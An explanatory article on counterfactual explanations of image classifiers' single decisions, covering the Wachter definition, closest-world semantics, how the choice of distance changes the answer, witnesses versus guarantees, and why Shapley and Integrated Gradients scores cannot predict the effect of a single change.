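# Counterfactual explanations of single decisions by image classifiers

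## The form of the explanation and the terms it uses

A counterfactual explanation of an image classification states that if a single picture had been different in a certain way, the classifier (a program that sorts pictures into classes) would have given a different output. For example, if a classifier that separates cats from dogs labels a photograph of a cat "cat", one possible explanation is that the probability of "cat" would have been 10% lower if the cat's pupils had been larger. This example comes from *Explaining in Style* (2021), a paper by Oran Lang and colleagues at Google. It is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it agrees with what the team found in a real cat-and-dog classifier. *Introducing StylEx* (Lang and Mosseri, 2022) reports that this classifier associates slit-like pupils with cats.

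A counterfactual explanation has the general form "had the input been x', the output would have been y' instead of y". The original image, x, is the photograph whose classification someone wants explained. The counterfactual image, x', is the same photograph with larger pupils and, ideally, nothing else altered. The actual output is y, and the target output, y', is the alternative that the explanation contrasts with it. If f is the classifier, the statement is true only if f(x) = y and f(x') = y'. The explanation must also describe the difference between x and x' in terms a person can take in, such as "larger pupils". A list of four thousand altered colour values would not meet this requirement, even if it recorded the same edit.

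Researchers often call the changed picture itself "the counterfactual" and don't state the explanation as a sentence. It helps to distinguish the picture from the sentence, because a viewer can compare the original and changed pictures and infer the wrong sentence.

Unlike most counterfactuals, f(x') = y' is easy to check, because anyone with access to the classifier can run it on the second image x' and read the output. Nobody can rerun the summer of 1914 with the archduke's car on a different route to see what would have happened.

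### What the classifier computes

To a classifier, a photograph is an array of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high holds 150,528 of them, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The classifier, these days usually a neural network, passes the array through many layers of simple arithmetic and ends with one raw score per class, the logit. A last step turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes whose logits are z_cat and z_dog,

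p(cat) = exp(z_cat) / (exp(z_cat) + exp(z_dog)),

and the predicted class is the one with the larger logit.

The last step compresses scores near 0 and 1, so the same change in a logit can produce a large or small change in probability. With the dog logit held at 0, lowering the cat logit from 2 to 1 lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.88 to 0.73, but lowering it from 6 to 5 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.993. This is a good reason to measure the effect of an edit in logits, as *Explaining in Style* does when it ranks attributes, the visible properties that a person can name, such as pupil size or an open mouth.

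The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. With two classes, it lies where the logits are equal and each probability is 0.5. An edit that lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.90 to 0.80 moves the photograph towards the boundary without reaching it, so the prediction is still "cat" and the edit explains a score. An edit that moves the photograph across the boundary causes a flip, a change of the predicted class. The pupil statement describes only a lower score, so it may not fully answer someone who wanted to know why the prediction was "cat" and not "dog".

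The picture with the larger pupils usually comes from a generator, a model trained to produce realistic images from a list of numbers. These numbers are the image's coordinates in the generator's latent space, and changing them edits the image. In the best case, changing a single coordinate widens the pupils and leaves the fur, the pose and the sofa unchanged. To edit a real photograph, one first needs its coordinates, which a second network, the encoder, estimates.

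### From loans to photographs

Counterfactual explanations were used for automated decisions about people before they were applied to images. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses European data protection law and what people could usefully learn about automated decisions that affect them. In its main example, a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. This form appealed because it doesn't describe the inside of the lender's software. Networks of the time already had more than ten million parameters, which are of no use to an applicant. With the explanation about income, the applicant can check whether the lender had the right figure, contest the decision, or reapply after a raise.

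Wachter and colleagues' definition, slightly shortened, is that the system returned score p because certain variables had the values v1, v2 and so on, and that it would have returned p' if those variables had instead had the values v1', v2', with all other variables constant. The definition draws on the philosopher David Lewis's idea of a "closest possible world". *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) summarizes Lewis's view as being that a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the nearest worlds where its condition does. Wachter and colleagues accordingly wanted an ideal explanation to change as little as possible. However, they thought several explanations from several nearby worlds would often help more than the single nearest one, which may depend on something the applicant cannot change.

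The Court of Justice of the European Union later expressed a similar idea in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit rating. The Court held that it could be appropriate to tell such a customer to what extent changes in the personal data would have led to a different result, and that providing the algorithm alone would not be an intelligible explanation.

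The variables in a loan application have names, such as "income", so the name describes what changed. A photograph has 150,528 colour values and no variable for a feature such as pupil size. Hardly any of these values means anything alone, so a statement about them can satisfy the 2017 definition exactly and still be unreadable. *Explaining in Style* adds the requirement that the difference between x and x' be easy to explain.

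The clause rules out some images that do change the output. A random photograph of a dog gets the output "dog", but it differs from the cat photograph in so many ways that it doesn't isolate what the classifier depends on. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. It differs so little from the original that a person looking at it cannot tell what changed.

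Not everyone includes this requirement in the definition. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) accepts, in principle, any image that changes the classification, and treats closeness to the original as a matter of quality. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) starts from the smallest change to the feature values that produces a chosen output, and then has to deal with adversarial examples, which often fit that description. Shukla's definition is closer to the Google team's and requires a counterfactual to change only a small set of meaningful concepts. The disagreement is partly about whether to call the random dog a bad explanation, as the loosest definition does, or not an explanation at all. The strict definition seems better, because the person who asked about the cat learns nothing about the classifier from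 the dog.

### Why this output rather than that one

The best argument that a contrast with some other output can explain a decision comes from research on how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and identified several findings that AI researchers had mostly ignored. One is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. Another is that explanations are selective. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and are good at picking one or two causes from a possibly infinite number, though with predictable biases.

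Miller's running example is an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods. In this simplified example, a spider has eight legs, eight eyes and no wings, while a beetle has six legs, two eyes and two wings. If someone asks why a picture was classified as "spider" instead of "beetle", the explanation can cite the eight legs without mentioning the eyes or wings. But eight legs don't explain "spider" instead of "octopus", and in the dialogue Miller wrote for the program, it replies to that question that it only classifies arthropods. Likewise, the target output for any real classifier must be one it can produce, so a user whose alternative is not among its classes cannot get the kind of counterfactual explanation they want.

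Miller takes the terms "fact" and "foil" from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The fact is what happened, and the foil is the outcome that someone expected instead. The foil is easy to confuse with the counterfactual, which concerns the cause. In the form above, y' is the foil and x' is the counterfactual case. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) criticizes researchers for often conflating contrastive and counterfactual explanations, and notes that the distinction blurs when there are only two classes. If the only classes are "cat" and "dog", any edit that stops the classifier from answering "cat" makes it answer "dog". But *Explaining in Style* examines, among others, a classifier for 200 species of bird. An edit that merely stops this classifier from answering "Brewer's blackbird" could change its answer to any of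 the other 199 species. Someone who took the bird for a yellow-bellied flycatcher needs the edit that changes the answer to that species.

Some philosophers question the contrastive view. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks that traditional theories could cope even if they were. Miller mentions Van Bouwel and Weber, who argue that a plain question about why an object has some property need not imply an alternative. In their view, people ask plain questions out of curiosity and contrastive ones when something surprises them. This disagreement may not matter much for single classifications, because a person who queries a label has usually been surprised by it. A contrastive question is also easier to answer, since it calls only for what differs between the two cases, whereas a complete account of why the network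 labelled an image "cat" would have to include every cause.

### What a heat map leaves out

The most common visual explanation is the heat map, an overlay that colours the regions of a picture by how much they mattered to the output. On the cat photograph, it might highlight the eyes. This is enough for some purposes, such as finding out which of several objects mattered. But Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, point out that heat maps show the "where" but usually not the "what". The map highlights the eyes in the same way whether the classifier responds to the size of the pupils, their shape or the colour of the iris, and it does not show whether the pupils would have to grow or shrink. Properties without a particular location, such as an overall colour cast, are even harder to mark. Sometimes there is nothing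 to mark, as in the scans discussed in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, in which a classifier found no tumour. Methods that look for the decisive region by masking parts of the image work poorly on such scans, but a counterfactual image can show what would have had to be there for the answer to be different.

### The classifier and the leaf

A counterfactual explanation describes the classifier, though it is very easy to misread as a description of the cats, leaves or patients in the images. One of the classifiers in *Explaining in Style* sorts photographs of leaves into healthy and sick. For one leaf that it scored as sick, the team altered three attributes in the image. Each alteration moved the output only a little, but together they flipped the decision to healthy, although the leaf itself had not changed.

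The edit can also run the other way, adding to a healthy leaf whatever the classifier treats as a sign of disease. For this classifier, the strongest attributes matched known signs such as rot. But if most of the sick leaves in the training pictures had been lying on a dark table, a classifier could learn to rely on the table. An image altered until it scored "sick" would then show a healthy leaf on a dark table. The explanation would be correct, because the classifier does rely on the table; Lang and Mosseri write that their method "explains a classifier, not reality". It would also reveal a shortcut, which is a feature that the classifier uses although it does not define the class.

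Lang and colleagues studied a real case of this kind in medicine, a classifier that predicts low haemoglobin, a blood measurement, from photographs of the outside of the eye. Eye makeup was one of the attributes it responded to, and it predicted lower haemoglobin when eyeliner was thicker and denser. According to Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), the likely reason is that women wear makeup more often than men and tend to have lower haemoglobin. So it can be true of a given photograph that the classifier would have scored low haemoglobin as more likely if there had been more eyeliner, but this does not show that eyeliner lowers haemoglobin.

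Wachter and colleagues built this limit into their account. They derive their explanations from sentences of the form "if q were false, S would not believe p". Such a sentence describes what S believes, and S may be wrong. In their example, someone believes a person is more trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief even though it doesn't make the person more trustworthy.

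In causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, answering a counterfactual question about the world also requires a model of what causes what. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), a paper on explaining deepfake detectors, writes the full counterfactual query as P(Y_{X=x'} = y | E = e), the probability that the outcome Y would have been y if we had set X to x', given the observed evidence e. For a classifier, the paper replaces this query with a search for a suitably altered image, on the ground that there is no true causal graph to consult. That seems reasonable as long as the question is only about the classifier. A cat's pupils widen in dim light, so a causal account of a cat with wider pupils would have to include a darker room. A photograph edited only to widen the pupils keeps the daylight, but its score still shows how the classifier behaves.

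Some researchers want to know how the world itself would have differed. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* examines how a patient's retina would have looked if the patient had had diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. A changed classifier score cannot answer this, so the researchers had experts judge the generated images. The experts could not tell the generated colour photographs from real ones, but they identified the generated OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section, more often than chance. For explaining a classifier, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, prefer a crude picture that correctly shows the features the classifier uses to a beautiful one that hides them.

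## Stating the claim: the alternative output, the distance and the nearest image

Stating a counterfactual explanation requires choosing which other output to ask about, which changes to the image to allow, and how to measure the size of a change. Different choices can lead to different explanations of the same classifier's decision about the same photograph, and both explanations can be right.

### Choosing the target output

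The target output can be a named class, any class other than the actual one, or a score. A user of the classifier for 200 species of bird can test how fragile a label is by looking for the smallest change that produces any other species. The smallest change that produces one named species is at least as large, and often larger, because that species may not be the nearest of the 199 alternatives.

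Some methods accept only a named target class. One can still use them to find the smallest change that produces a different class, by running them for every alternative and keeping the smallest result. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, did this when comparing several methods on tabular data. For the bird classifier, it would take 199 searches.

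A score makes sense as the target when people use the output as a number. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades, and asked what would have had to change for a given student to get an average prediction. The claim that the probability of "cat" would have been 10% lower if the pupils had been larger also targets a score. The drawback is that the amount is usually arbitrary. A cat-and-dog classifier has a definite decision boundary, but nothing about the classifier singles out a drop of 10%.

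### The optimisation problem

Once the target is fixed, the search for a counterfactual image is an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x') subject to f(x') = y',

where d measures how far the changed image x' is from the original x, and the search runs only over the images that the explainer allows. One explainer might allow any array of valid colour values, and another only realistic photographs or only edits to the eyes.

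When y' is a class, the condition is either met or not, so an optimiser that works in small steps gets no hint of whether it is getting closer. Wachter and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a penalty. With f as the score and y' as the desired score, they minimise

λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x').

The first term is zero when the score hits the target, and λ sets the weight of a miss relative to a change to the input. They solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough. The method uses the same tools as training a network, but the optimiser adjusts the example and keeps the network's weights fixed, the reverse of what happens in training. The optimiser can get stuck at a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so they start it from several random points and keep the best result.

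### How the distance changes the answer

The choice of distance d matters a great deal, as a made-up classifier with two features, a and b, shows. Its score is f(x) = 3a + b − 5. It outputs "sick" when the score is positive and "healthy" when it is negative, so the decision boundary is the line 3a + b = 5. The original input, x = (1, 1), scores −1, so the classifier outputs "healthy".

Suppose d is the Euclidean distance, √((a' − 1)² + (b' − 1)²). The shortest path to the boundary line is at right angles to it, so a and b change in the ratio 3 to 1. Increasing a by 3t and b by t raises the score by 9t + t = 10t, so reaching the boundary takes t = 0.1. The nearest boundary point is therefore (1.3, 1.1), at a distance of about 0.316, and the explanation includes both features.

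Now suppose d is the summed absolute distance, |a' − 1| + |b' − 1|. Changing either feature by one unit adds the same distance, but a unit of a raises the score by 3 and a unit of b raises it by only 1, so the shortest way to reach the boundary is to change a alone. The nearest boundary point is now (1.33, 1), at a distance of 0.333, compared with 0.4 for (1.3, 1.1), and the explanation mentions only a.

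Both points lie on the boundary, so the two explanations are equally accurate. The second is easier to say and remember, but someone who hears it alone may think that b does not affect the decision.

Wachter and colleagues suggest a variant that divides each change by how much the feature typically varies in the data. If a typically varies by 0.1 and b by 1, raising a by 1/3 gives a distance of 3.33, while raising b by 1 gives a distance of 1. The nearest boundary point becomes (1, 2), and the explanation mentions only b, even though the classifier and the original haven't changed.

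The same effect appears in the team's real data on law students. For one student with an earlier grade average of 3.7 and an entrance exam score of 48, the network predicted an above-average first year. The team asked what would have brought the prediction down to the average. With the plain squared distance, the exam score fell only to 45.9, while the grade average fell to −1.6, which is impossible. Grade averages span a few points and exam scores span dozens, so the plain distance treats a large change in grades as a small one. After the team rescaled the features by their spread, the result was a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

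The student's case also shows why it matters which changes are allowed. The data code race as either 0 or 1, but before the team restricted the search to those two values, it gave this student a race of 0.9.

The examples so far stop at the boundary, but a flip requires crossing it, and there is no nearest point on the other side. For any point just past the boundary, another lies closer to it. David Lewis made the same observation about a line one inch long, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* discusses. If we suppose the line had been longer than an inch, then for any length we name, a slightly shorter one would be closer to its actual length. In practice, the solution is to require a small margin. When Ignatiev and colleagues searched neural networks, they required the new class to win by at least 0.0001. Digital photographs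 avoid the problem in principle, because each colour value has only 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images is finite.

A related weakness of the penalty version is that its best point can fall short of the boundary. In the two-feature example, with a target score of 0 and the squared Euclidean distance, the best point for a given λ has a score of −1/(10λ + 1). That is −0.09 for λ = 1 and −0.001 for λ = 100, so the point approaches the boundary as λ grows but is always still classified as "healthy". One should therefore set the target slightly past the boundary and run the classifier on the result. In Ignatiev and colleagues' comparison, an implementation of the penalty method returned a valid point that changed the prediction in 92% of cases for one kind of classifier and 89% for another.

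### Closest worlds and nearest images

The nearest image corresponds to the closest possible world in David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which he and Robert Stalnaker developed around 1970. For a counterfactual to be true on this account, its consequent must hold in all the closest worlds where the antecedent, the part after "if", holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes this as arguably the most popular analysis among philosophers. The account can explain why adding to the antecedent sometimes overturns the conclusion. For example, a certain match would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if they had struck it in a room without oxygen. Both claims can be true because the closest worlds in which someone strikes the match have oxygen.

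How a counterfactual about an image can be checked depends on how specific its antecedent is. "Had the input been exactly x'" describes a single array of numbers, so no distance is needed to select an image, and one run of the classifier settles whether the statement is true. "Had the cat's pupils been larger" fits a vast number of images, including some in which the fur is a different colour or the cat has left the sofa. The distance is then used to select the images in which the pupils are larger and little else has changed, as closeness is in Lewis's account. People usually read a sentence of this second kind, although the researcher has checked only one of the first kind.

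Philosophers have not agreed on what makes one world closer than another. Lewis at first relied on ordinary overall similarity. Kit Fine objected that it seems true that if President Nixon had pressed a button that launches nuclear missiles, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which the button fails and history carries on is far more similar to ours than one devastated by nuclear war. Lewis replied with a ranking in which avoiding large violations of the laws of nature matters most, and rough similarity in particular facts matters little or not at all. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, gives counterexamples to this ranking and proposes a different principle.

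Explanations of classifiers avoid part of this difficulty. The network plays the role of the laws of nature, and everyone agrees to hold it fixed while the input changes, so nobody has to weigh a changed image against a malfunctioning network. The explainer still has to weigh some changes in the image against others, but must do so openly, by choosing a formula for d. This makes the claim more precise than everyday talk about what would have happened, though the choice of formula is still a matter of judgement.

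### One witness or a guarantee

Showing that x' is the nearest image with the target output is much harder than showing that it has the target output, because it requires ruling out every nearer image. If each value in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels can change by only one level out of 256, about 300,000 images differ from the photograph in one value, and about 45 billion differ in two. Researchers who present the nearest counterfactual image therefore usually mean the nearest one their search found. If someone later finds a nearer one, x' still gets the output y', but part of the change may have been unnecessary.

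A third claim, stronger in another way, is that the output would flip for every image changed in this manner. Ignatiev and colleagues distinguish a witness, which is one input that differs from the original and gets another output, from a guarantee that covers many inputs. Their example uses three yes-or-no features, represented here by attributes of a leaf. Suppose a classifier outputs "sick" if a leaf has both yellow edges and spots, or if it has rot. The original leaf has yellow edges but no spots or rot, so the output is "healthy". Three other leaves differ from it in a single attribute. Removing the yellow edges doesn't change the output, but adding either spots or rot does, so the spotted leaf and the rotten leaf are both witnesses. An explanation that follows Lewis and Stalnaker has to cover all the closest leaves that get another output, so it reads "had the leaf had spots or rot,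 the output would have been 'sick'".

The team also propose a form between the two. They start from one witness and work out which unchanged features have to stay as they are. Adding spots makes the output "sick" as long as the edges stay yellow, whether or not there is rot. Adding rot makes it "sick" whatever the edges and spots are like. Someone who saw just the two changed leaves could not tell that only the first change depends on the yellow edges.

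Ignatiev and colleagues tested these ideas on 3,755 predictions from 21 sets of tabular data. For classifiers made of many small decision trees, the search for all the closest inputs with another output exceeded its five-minute limit 428 times. When it finished, it found between 1 and 17,697 of them, with a median of 19. Computing the in-between form took a median of half a second, and on average 58% of the features could take any value without affecting the result. The guarantees for neural networks were narrower, as only 17% of the features could vary freely. About a fifth of these guarantees covered nothing beyond the witness, although choosing a better witness improved both figures. The networks had at most 60 inputs and 1,121 adjustable weights, and the team tested no images. For a photograph with 150,528 inputs and a network with millions of weights, a counterfactual image is normally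 only a witness.

### The edit as an intervention

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation is a way to understand the edit without comparing possible worlds. For Woodward, explaining an outcome means showing which factors it depends on and how, so that one can say what would happen if someone intervened on them. Editing an image fits this description because someone sets part of the input to new values, leaves the rest alone and runs the classifier again. Wachter and colleagues similarly liken their method to the "mini-surgeries" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

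Interventions of this kind have fewer side effects than most interventions in life. An applicant who changes career will probably see their income change too, but altering one pixel of a stored image does not affect the pixel next to it. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, state this assumption of independence explicitly and note that many methods share it.

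White, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, turned Woodward's account into a method called CLEAR Image. They tried it on a classifier that detects pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. A generator first produces a healthy-looking version of the X-ray. The program divides both versions into the same segments, copies every combination of one to four segments from the healthy version into the original, and runs the classifier on each result. A combination counts as a counterfactual if it flips the output to "healthy" and restoring any one of its segments would undo the flip.

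For one X-ray, the classifier gave a probability of effusion of 1. Replacing segment 4 alone made no difference, and neither did replacing segment 11 alone. Replacing both lowered the probability to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5, which flipped the output. An experimenter who tried one segment at a time would have concluded that neither mattered. Replacing a single segment flipped the output for only 17% of the X-rays, while 78% needed two, three or four replacements, and the remaining 5% did not flip with any combination of up to four.

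White and colleagues argue that a list of flips is an incomplete explanation because it doesn't show how much each part of the image matters or how the parts combine. Their program therefore also fits an equation that predicts the classifier's probability based on which segments are original and which are replaced with healthy ones. For the pair above, the equation gave 0.44 and the classifier gave 0.43. They point out that physicists would not accept a list of counterfactuals in place of a governing equation. That standard seems too strict when someone asks only why one X-ray was not "healthy", since the flip answers that question. The equation also covers only replacements from one healthy version, and another generator would supply different segments. Still, the X-ray in which two segments mattered only together is a good reason to test combinations before saying what a classifier depends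 on.

### Several true explanations of one image

In the same X-ray, replacing segments 3 and 11 also flipped the output, so two explanations are true, each changing two segments. The choice of distance can also create ties. If the two-feature classifier had the score a + b − 3, the boundary points nearest to (1, 1) in summed absolute distance would include (2, 1), (1, 2) and every point on the line between them.

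Lewis and Stalnaker disagreed about ties. Their example was a pair of statements: "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" and "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Verdi would have been French". Lewis held that neither is true, because the two kinds of world are equally close. Stalnaker held that one is true but that it is indeterminate which. Lewis's view is the more cautious one to apply to the X-ray. If the two pairs were the only ones tied for nearest, one could say that segment 11 would have had to look healthy for the output to be "healthy", but one could not say this of segment 4, even though it belongs to a good counterfactual.

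Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several explanations, which can come from the different points where their optimiser ends up. Having more than one matters most to someone checking a classifier for bias. If a counterfactual changes the person's race and every change in it is needed to alter the decision, the decision depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because another might have changed it. Likewise, an explanation of the cat photograph that mentions only the pupils is no evidence that the fur made no difference. It is impractical to show a user many more than a handful of alternatives, let alone 17,697. A reasonable compromise is to show a few that change clearly different things, state which distance was used, and avoid calling any of them "the reason".

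### Necessary or sufficient

Even if the output for a photograph would have been "dog" had the pupils been larger, it does not follow that small pupils are necessary for "cat" or that large pupils are sufficient for "dog".

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, divide counterfactual explanations into necessary and sufficient reasons. A necessary reason is a part of the original input that cannot change without changing the output. A sufficient reason is a set of new values that produces a different output. In their example, a classifier recommends an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It recommends the cinema on a freezing day for a friend who likes reading. If the friend had liked skiing, it would have recommended the mountains. Liking reading was not necessary for the cinema, because the classifier would also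 have recommended it to someone who liked climbing. Liking skiing is not sufficient for the mountains either, because the classifier recommends them to a skier only if the day is freezing, and on a mild day it recommends the cinema.

Amgoud and Cooper classify nearly all existing methods as giving sufficient reasons that apply to one input. They also prove that no method can always return an explanation while using only values that differ from the original and guaranteeing that those values would change the output regardless of the rest of the input. A counterfactual image that passes its check therefore shows that the change was sufficient given everything else in that image. If the change is also minimal, as CLEAR Image requires, each part of it was necessary for that flip, though a different change might also have worked.

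Counterfactuals also help show which features were sufficient for the original output. Adding either spots or rot would have made the yellow-edged leaf "sick", so the absence of both guarantees "healthy", whatever the edges are like. More generally, Ignatiev and colleagues use the fact that a set of features that guarantees the output must contain at least one feature from every minimal change that could alter it.

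Sometimes an image contains more than one sufficient condition. In another of White and colleagues' X-rays, copying either diseased segment 9 or diseased segment 11 into the healthy version raised the probability of effusion above 0.99. In the fitted equation, the healthy version has a total of −4.9, or a probability of about 0.01. Adding segment 9 contributes 11.7, which brings the total to 6.8 and the probability to 0.999. Neither segment was necessary, because the other was there. Philosophers call this overdetermination and illustrate it with two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The team found it in 17% of the X-rays.

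Kelly and Chockler define both conditions for pixels. A sufficient set is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the original label when a mask covers the rest of the image, and a necessary set is a minimal set that changes the label when masked. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* builds on the same notion of sufficiency. In Kelly and Chockler's photograph of a ladybug, a small set of pixels is sufficient for the label "ladybug". Uncovering a few more pixels changes the label to "eft", a young newt, even though the classifier labels the whole photograph "ladybug". So whether part of an image is sufficient for a label depends on what fills the rest of the image.

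## Attribution scores and the effect of a single change

Feature attribution, which produces most heat maps, gives each pixel, region or attribute a score for its share of a classifier's output, such as how much the spots on a leaf contributed to the score for "sick". What the classifier would have answered if the leaf had had no spots is a different question, and its answer is the output for one other image. The two best-known attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, average over many images besides the one in question, so their scores can't safely be read as predictions about a single change. People often read them this way, taking a high score to mean that the output would fall without the feature and a zero to mean that nothing would happen.

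### What the scores measure

The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂x_i, the rate at which the output f changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount and the rest of the image stays fixed. Because it describes only tiny changes, it can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although setting the input to 0 would reduce the output to 0. The output of a classifier that is already certain of "cat" can be similarly flat.

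Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the original image x with a reference input r, often a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight path between them:

IG_i = (x_i − r_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂x_i dα.

With a black reference, increasing α brightens the image from black to the original photograph. The method averages each pixel's gradient over all the brightness levels, then multiplies the average by the pixel's distance from black. In practice, 20 to 300 steps are enough to approximate the integral. The scores add up to f(x) − f(r), the difference between the outputs for the original and the reference, a property called completeness.

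Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply them to an image, one starts from the reference, adds the features of the original one at a time, and notes how much the output changes as each arrives. The change depends on which features are already there, so the method averages over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

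The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and n is the number of features. v(S) is the output when the features in S have their original values and the others have their reference values. The factor in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into a method called SHAP. SHAP uses the training data as its reference rather than a single image, so v(S) is the average output when only the features in S are known. They also proved that, among methods that give each feature one score and add the scores up, only Shapley values satisfy completeness and two further conditions. One of these is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context.

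Computing exact Shapley values takes many runs of the classifier. A photograph divided into 20 regions has 1,048,576 combinations of regions, and changing the pixels of a 100 by 100 image one at a time, in a single order, takes 10,000 runs. Software therefore samples the combinations or blocks out whole groups of pixels.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on a simple function. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the reference is (0, 0) and the original is (1, 3). The first input is always the smaller one along the straight path between them, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole score of 1. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because whichever input is changed last raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature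 Attribution* and conclude that an attribution is meaningful only relative to choices like the reference and the path. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices.

### Equal scores, different answers

Suppose a leaf has both spots and rot, and the reference leaf has neither. Three classifiers score the leaf for disease. The OR classifier outputs 1 if the leaf has either attribute, the AND classifier outputs 1 only if it has both, and the third outputs the mean, which is 0.5 for one attribute and 1 for two.

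The two attributes can be added in either order. With OR, the first attribute added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. With AND, the first adds nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. With the mean, each attribute adds 0.5 in either order. Each attribute's average contribution over the two orders is therefore 0.5 in all three cases.

| Classifier | Output for the leaf | Shapley value of spots | Shapley value of rot | Output without the spots |
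|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scores alone are not enough to tell whether removing the spots would change the classifier's output completely, partly or not at all. This leaf also has rot, so the effect of removing its spots is the effect of adding spots to a leaf that already has rot. The Shapley value averages that effect with the effect of adding spots to a leaf without rot.

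Integrated Gradients does no better here. If a and b are the amounts of spots and rot, a smooth version of OR is a + b − ab and a smooth version of AND is ab. At the point (α, α) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for a is 1 − α in the OR classifier and α in the AND classifier, and both average 0.5 over the path. The plain gradient at the original leaf is 0 for OR, 1 for AND and 0.5 for the mean, which is exactly how far each output falls when the spots disappear. The match is exact because each formula is linear in a when b is fixed, which is rarely true of classifiers.

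*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) uses the same OR and AND pair and adds a case with three features. When the third feature is present, the rule outputs 1 only if both of the others are present. When it is absent, the rule outputs 1 only if exactly one of the others is present. An input with all three features gets a 1, and removing the third changes the output to 0. Yet the third feature's Shapley value is zero, because it raises the output by 1 in the two orders where it is added last, lowers it by 1 in the two where it is added second, and makes no difference in the two where it is added first.

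They also show that a feature can affect a score without affecting the decision. In another example, the score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, where each feature is 0 or 1 and the decision is "yes" if the score is at least 1. For an input with all three features, the Shapley values for the score are 6, 6 and 10. A₃ has the largest value, but it can never change the decision, because it adds to the score only when A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those is enough for a "yes". Likewise, an attribute could add a lot to the logit for "cat" in a photograph that would have been classified as a cat without it.

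These rules are artificial, but the OR and AND pattern also appeared in a simulated lending system that the team built from data on 71,938 real loans. The system refused applicants whose predicted probability of default was above 23%. One refused applicant would have got the loan if either the loan amount or their income had been average, and when the team counted only those two features, SHAP gave each a score of 0.5. The team then lowered the cutoff by 2.5 percentage points, so that the applicant would have needed both changes, but SHAP still gave each feature 0.5.

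### A score of zero

An attribution score can be misleading even when the classifier's output depends on only one feature. Let t measure how far an animal's mouth is open, from 0 (closed) to 1 (wide open), and suppose a classifier's score for "dog" is f(t) = 4t(1 − t). In the original photograph t = 1, and in the reference t = 0. The output is 0 in both, so any complete method has to give the mouth a score of 0. In Integrated Gradients, the gradient 4 − 8t is positive over the first half of the path and negative over the second, and the two halves cancel. Yet half closing the mouth would raise the output from 0 to its maximum of 1.

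The gradient at t = 1 is −4, which correctly indicates that closing the mouth a little raises the output. However, it predicts the effect of larger changes poorly. Extending the slope in a straight line gives an output of 2 for a half-open mouth and 4 for a closed one, while the real outputs are 1 and 0.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the scores can guarantee that a careful reader will usually be able to predict how the classifier would react to a change.

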